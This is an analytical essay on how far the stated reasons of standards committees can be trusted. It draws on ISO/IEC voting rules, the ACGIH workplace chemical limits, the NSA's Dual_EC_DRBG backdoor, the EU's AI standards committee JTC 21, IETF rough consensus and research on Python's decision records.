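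When the chair judges that the members have reached consensus, the text goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, the organisation publishes it. Otherwise a revised version can go to a final six-week vote, during which nobody can amend it.

Both organisations define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the definition in its entry *consensus* (2013). The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. But the chair only has to establish whether any important interest still opposes the text, not why the others support it.

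Suppose a committee drafts a clause that requires AI developers to keep their test logs for five years. One delegate supports it so that investigators can study accidents. A large company supports it because it already keeps its logs that long and expects smaller rivals to struggle to do the same. A consumer group wanted ten years but accepts five, and another delegate stops objecting because the meeting has run into a second day. The committee has reached consensus on five years without sharing a reason for it. The agreement could even be spurious unanimity, in which two members expect the clause to have opposite effects and each supports it for the effect they expect.

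Under a unanimity rule, every voter's reason can be necessary, but under consensus only some members' reasons can be. ISO/IEC rules let the committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve such an objection, but if they can't, they can record it and carry on. If they doubt that a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote may be enough. So whether the consumer group's reason for accepting five years was necessary depends on how seriously the chair would have taken its opposition, which we can't tell from the published standard.

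### Only opponents have to explain

A national body that votes against a draft must submit technical comments, or its vote doesn't count. A body that votes in favour doesn't have to explain its vote, and it can't make that vote conditional on changes.

Whether a no vote comes with technical comments can decide a close ballot. Suppose 24 participating countries vote. Fifteen are in favour, five vote no with technical comments, two vote no without any, and two abstain. The count excludes the abstentions and the two unexplained no votes, so five of 20 votes are negative, which is exactly the permitted quarter, and the draft passes. If those two countries had sent technical comments with their no votes, seven of 22 votes, or 32%, would have been negative and the draft would have failed.

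After the first vote, the committee's secretariat must send the national bodies a report with the text of all the comments and its response to each. Someone who obtained this report would learn a lot about why countries opposed the standard but perhaps nothing about why most supported it.

Even opponents of a draft can give only technical reasons in their comments. A country may oppose a draft because its manufacturers would have to redesign their products. Its delegates will then look for a technical fault in the text, and may well find a real one. That fault justifies their no vote, but their actual reason is the cost of the redesign.

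### The limits for chemicals in workplace air

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare a committee's stated rationale with the evidence behind its decisions. The best opportunity came from an American committee that sets threshold limit values (TLVs) for chemicals in workplace air. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines TLVs as concentrations at which "nearly all workers" can work day after day, for a whole career, without adverse health effects.

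Despite its name, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a voluntary association with no formal ties to the government, although its first members were public officials. After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, nearly all the limits on ACGIH's 1968 list became enforceable federal law, and many other countries copied them.

ACGIH says that its limits are not consensus standards. It describes a consensus process as one that canvasses all interested parties and finds a position acceptable to them, and says that its TLV committee gives a scientific opinion instead. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, reproduces this explanation in *Permissible Exposure Limits*. According to the *TLV/BEI Position Statement*, ACGIH bases the limits "solely on health factors" and does not consider whether industry can afford or achieve them.

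A committee's claim about its reasons is easier to test when it gives only one reason. In 1988 the committee's chairman, Ernest Mastromatteo, also said that the limits came from published research and that each had to have published documentation. An outsider could therefore check where the evidence came from and whether it supported the limits.

### Where the committee got its evidence

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) checked the 1986 documentation of nearly 600 substances for references to unpublished company letters, reports and conversations, and judged how much each limit depended on them. For 89 substances the unpublished information was important, and for another 15 it was the only basis for the limit. Together these 104 made up more than a sixth of the list.

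The count involves judgement, and Castleman and Ziem accept that other experts would have produced slightly different lists. Castleman had also often testified for workers suing asbestos companies, and defendants in such cases could argue that exposures had been below the TLV. But others could check the count against the documentation.

Castleman and Ziem had less success finding the evidence itself. For 25 of the 89 substances, the documentation named a person but not their employer. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for the material they had supplied, and nine sent old documents or commented on their work. Castleman and Ziem found well under half of the unpublished material. Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, told them that some of it had arrived by telephone. ACGIH's board refused to let them see the committee's minutes.

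Some of the documents that were found contained more than the committee had reported. For one iron compound, the committee's documentation cited a DuPont study of six rats as having "caused no fatalities". The study had also found shrunken testicles in all six rats. It is unclear whether DuPont had told the committee about this.

Minutes that survived elsewhere show who drafted the limits. From 1970 the committee included company scientists, listed as consultants, and gave them the main responsibility for many of their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow Chemical products assigned to one Dow toxicologist and 20 DuPont products assigned to two DuPont employees.

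At least one company scientist had known more than the public did. *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of data suppression, quotes a private 1959 letter in which V.K. Rowe, a Dow toxicologist, told his counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that he expected "rather appreciable injury" from regular exposure at 500 parts per million (ppm), the limit then. He asked his counterpart to keep the opinion confidential. Rowe became Dow's first representative on the committee 11 years later. The letter shows what he believed in 1959, but not what he told the committee after he joined it.

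The timing of a decision can rarely be seen, but it can for the limits on two lead compounds in petrol. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lowering both from 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre. On 1 April it heard from a DuPont employee that workers exposed to more than this had, on average, no more than a "high normal" amount of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised the limits to 0.10 and 0.15. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the message and think it was a phone call.

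The sequence makes it likely that the company's information changed the decision. It doesn't show that the committee wanted to help the company, because the information was about workers' health, and a committee that cared only about health might have acted on it too. In that case the members would have been careless rather than insincere. They also had few other sources of information, because before the 1970s the government had little access to factories and companies held most of the data on exposure and illness. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was "pathetic".

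### Whether the limits matched the health studies

In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) used the committee's own references to test the claim that the limits protected nearly everyone. Of the 488 chemicals in the 1976 documentation, 225 had limits based at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport collected 80% of the published studies cited for these chemicals and kept those that reported how much of the chemical people had breathed and how many had become ill or had irritation. They then ran a smaller search of the 1986 edition.

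| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of exposed people | 158 | 72 |
| People adversely affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure relative to the limit and share of people affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposure reported | 0.26 | 0.61 |

About one person in six or seven was affected at exposures the committee considered safe for nearly everyone. These averages depend heavily on one group of 1,182 people exposed to the explosive tetryl, of whom only 4% were affected. Without that group, the averages rise to 27% and 20%.

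The last two rows use r², which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. If the limits marked thresholds of harm, people breathing twice the limit should have been affected more often than people breathing half of it, whatever the chemical. The 1976 data showed almost no relation between exposure relative to the limit and how often people were affected. But the limits did rise and fall with the exposures reported in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport suggest that the committee had chosen levels it thought industry could realistically achieve.

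The second correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Very poisonous substances are likely to have low limits, and also low exposures because factories handle them more carefully. A committee that based a limit on a health study would also tend to choose a figure near the concentration in that study. And for the 1986 edition, Roach and Rappaport looked only for studies of exposures at or below the limit, which by itself would make the two numbers correlate.

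Their most direct evidence comes from comparing the committee's stated purpose for 28 substances with the findings of the cited studies. They concluded that 21 of the limits were above levels at which people had suffered adverse effects. For example, the committee recommended 100 ppm of acetaldehyde to prevent "excessive eye irritation", although most of the volunteers in a 1946 experiment had irritated eyes at 50 ppm. Some of the 21 cases contradict the committee less clearly. It set the limit for butyl alcohol to protect hearing and balance, but the study used to challenge that limit reported sore eyes and throats.

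Together, the comparisons make it unlikely that health was the committee's only reason. The comparisons don't show what the other reasons were, and Roach and Rappaport call the precise considerations "a matter of conjecture". But they also quote Stokinger, who had praised "realistic" limits based on industrial experience because large safety factors led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". According to Castleman and Ziem, the committee had itself acknowledged in a 1948 report that the limits balanced workers' health against the cost to industry.

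The committee would have set lenient limits whether it wanted to be realistic or to protect particular companies. To tell these motives apart, a researcher could compare limits drafted by an employee of the chemical's manufacturer with limits for similar chemicals drafted by somebody else. If company influence mattered, the first group should be more lenient. Neither study made this comparison.

### The committee's defence

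Committee members replied that they had never promised the limits would protect everybody. The annual booklet warned that a small percentage of workers might feel discomfort at or below a limit, and that a smaller percentage might become ill. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011) defends the limits on this ground, but 14% to 17% is more than a small percentage. It also says that experts had traditionally judged it infeasible, for engineering or economic reasons, to set limits low enough to protect the most sensitive people. If that was also the committee's thinking, then feasibility influenced the limits, which ACGIH now denies.

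Stokinger also said in 1988 that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious health effects at exposures within the limits. Many of the effects that Roach and Rappaport counted were irritation, which Stokinger might not have called serious. But the committee itself had cut the limit for benzene from 100 ppm to 10 and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5. Roach and Rappaport ask whether the earlier limits had protected nearly all workers.

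ACGIH answered the complaint about company scientists by saying that the full committee approved every limit and was collectively responsible. On this account, the health rationale was the group's reason, whoever wrote the draft. Castleman and Ziem object that a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances and that each unpaid member also had their own drafts to prepare. Members who can't check a draft may approve it because they trust its author, in which case the author's reasons matter more than the committee's formal approval suggests.

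In the edition that began to appear in 1991, ACGIH removed the references to unpublished company information and cited only published research. According to Castleman and Ziem, it did not review the limits while doing so. One member recommended reviewing the limit for ethylene oxide because of what they had found during the rewriting, but the committee voted against it. If this account is right, the committee chose the limits before it assembled the new references, so those references can't explain why it chose them, even if they could justify the limits. A reader with only the later edition could not tell that the limits came first.

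### Dual_EC_DRBG

A committee can also sincerely accept a technical reason from a participant whose own reason is different. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's communications and intercepts other people's. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three, but the technical case for including it was that its security depended on a well-studied mathematical problem. The others relied on different tools, so a discovery that broke them might leave it intact.

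In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose two constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that let them predict the generator's output. They did not claim that anyone had done so.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. The newspaper also reported that, in one memo, the agency said it had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". NIST quickly advised people to stop using the generator and then dropped it from the revised standard.

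Emails that NIST later released show that in 2004 a NIST cryptographer asked a colleague on the project where one of the constants came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. If the NSA had wanted only a fourth method based on different mathematics, it would have had little reason to forbid public discussion. It could have had an innocent reason for rejecting the alternative, such as equipment that already used the old constants, but that would not obviously have needed to be secret.

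NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The committee reported in 2014 that NIST had too few cryptographers and had depended too much on the NSA's. It thought NIST could keep consulting the NSA but needed enough expertise to assess the agency's advice and reject it when warranted. It also called for a more open process with better records.

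The review explains how the generator got into the standard better than it explains why the NSA wanted it there. NIST's staff may have believed the mathematical argument, or they may have included the generator mainly because they trusted the NSA, which had proposed it, and used the argument as a justification. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 "regrettable". He wrote that the Defense Department's cost of switching had not been a good enough reason to continue, but he did not say that the agency had planted the weakness.

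Outsiders could comment on the draft before NIST published it, and cryptographers sent in criticisms. Public comment let them look for faults in the text but gave them no access to the exchange about the constants.

### The European committee on AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, for example on accuracy and human oversight, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a standard endorsed by the European Commission is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work of writing these standards to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

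National standards bodies send delegations to JTC 21 and nominate the experts who write its drafts. Organisations that represent consumers, trade unions and small businesses can take part but cannot vote. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias Baked In*, a report on the committee's membership. Of the 143 members it identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The campaigners argued that large technology companies were in effect writing the rules for their own products.

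Defenders of the system reply that companies supply the expertise. People who build AI systems know which tests are possible and what they cost, and few universities or charities can pay someone to attend meetings for several years. The TLV committee was in a similar position because the companies whose chemicals it assessed had most of the data. Its history suggests that the concern can remain even if the defenders are right, because the member who knows most about a product often has the most to lose from a strict rule.

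A headcount is still weak evidence of why the committee chose a particular clause, because companies want different things. A firm that sells AI models may want few duties for developers, while a hospital supplier that buys them may want many, and a consultancy may profit from complicated rules whoever has to follow them. Knowing who drafted each clause and who asked for changes would be more useful. Castleman and Ziem used this information to go beyond counting members.

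JTC 21's records are mostly private. CEN and CENELEC publish the titles of its projects and the stage each has reached, and the public can comment on a draft through a national standards body once it reaches the first formal vote. Minutes, earlier drafts and members' comments normally stay within the committee. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law, but the ruling covers only the finished texts and not the committee's arguments for them.

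The committee has also been short of time, and it missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC assigned a small drafting group to finish the most delayed texts, and allowed a standard to go straight to publication if it passed its first vote. Later that month, a draft on quality management became the first of the requested standards to reach that vote. The plan was to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission would then have to assess them before they could have legal effect.

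These shortcuts will probably make the committee's reasons harder to recover. When fewer people are in the room where a clause changes, fewer can later explain why it changed. Skipping the final vote also removes one of the occasions when opponents must give their reasons in writing.

### Committees that argue in public

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, does most of its work on public mailing lists. Anyone can join, and participants speak for themselves rather than for a country or an employer. Its working groups do not decide by formal votes. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains how they reach agreement.

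According to Resnick, a group has "rough consensus" when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated every one. A group with a hundred people in favour and five against may lack rough consensus if the five have found a problem that nobody has addressed. It may have rough consensus with only five in favour if the hundred against are repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with, as might happen if a company sent its employees to object. A chair who followed this advice could set an objection aside only after somebody had explained why it was wrong or why the group could live with the problem, however many people supported the proposal.

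Resnick also rejects horse-trading, in which one engineer drops an objection in return for support on something else. ISO's definition would allow that bargain, because the opposition has ended. IETF consensus therefore requires more agreement on reasons than ISO consensus does, though RFC 7282 is advisory.

The archive shows an outsider who raised each objection, when, and what answer they got, but it doesn't fully reveal people's reasons. Supporters of a proposal can say they like it without explaining why, many participants work for companies with an interest in the result, and some of the persuading happens in corridors and private messages. A permanent public record may also make people more guarded, as it seems to have done at the Federal Reserve.

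Large archives are hard to search, so researchers have tried to automate the job. The programming language Python has developed largely through public email lists and written proposals. *Extracting Rationale for Open Source Software Development Decisions* (Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger, 2021) analyses about 1.5 million emails from those lists. It describes a program, Rationale Miner, that uses several rules of thumb to pick out sentences likely to explain why a proposal succeeded or failed.

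What is called the rationale for a decision about Python is often the way the community settled the matter, such as consensus among the main developers or a ruling by Python's creator, Guido van Rossum. An observer needs to know this decision rule before asking which reasons were necessary, but knowing that the developers agreed isn't enough to tell what persuaded them.

Van Rossum's own rulings are easier to interpret. In 2003 Python's users voted on how to write a choice between two values in a single line, and no option won clearly. Two years later he picked a form himself. According to the written proposal, he was motivated by the mistakes people kept making with the existing workaround. Since he had the final say, his reason explains the decision, provided that he reported it accurately.

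He gave up that role in 2018, and the developers now elect a steering council of five. The council usually announces its decision on a proposal in a single message on behalf of all its members.
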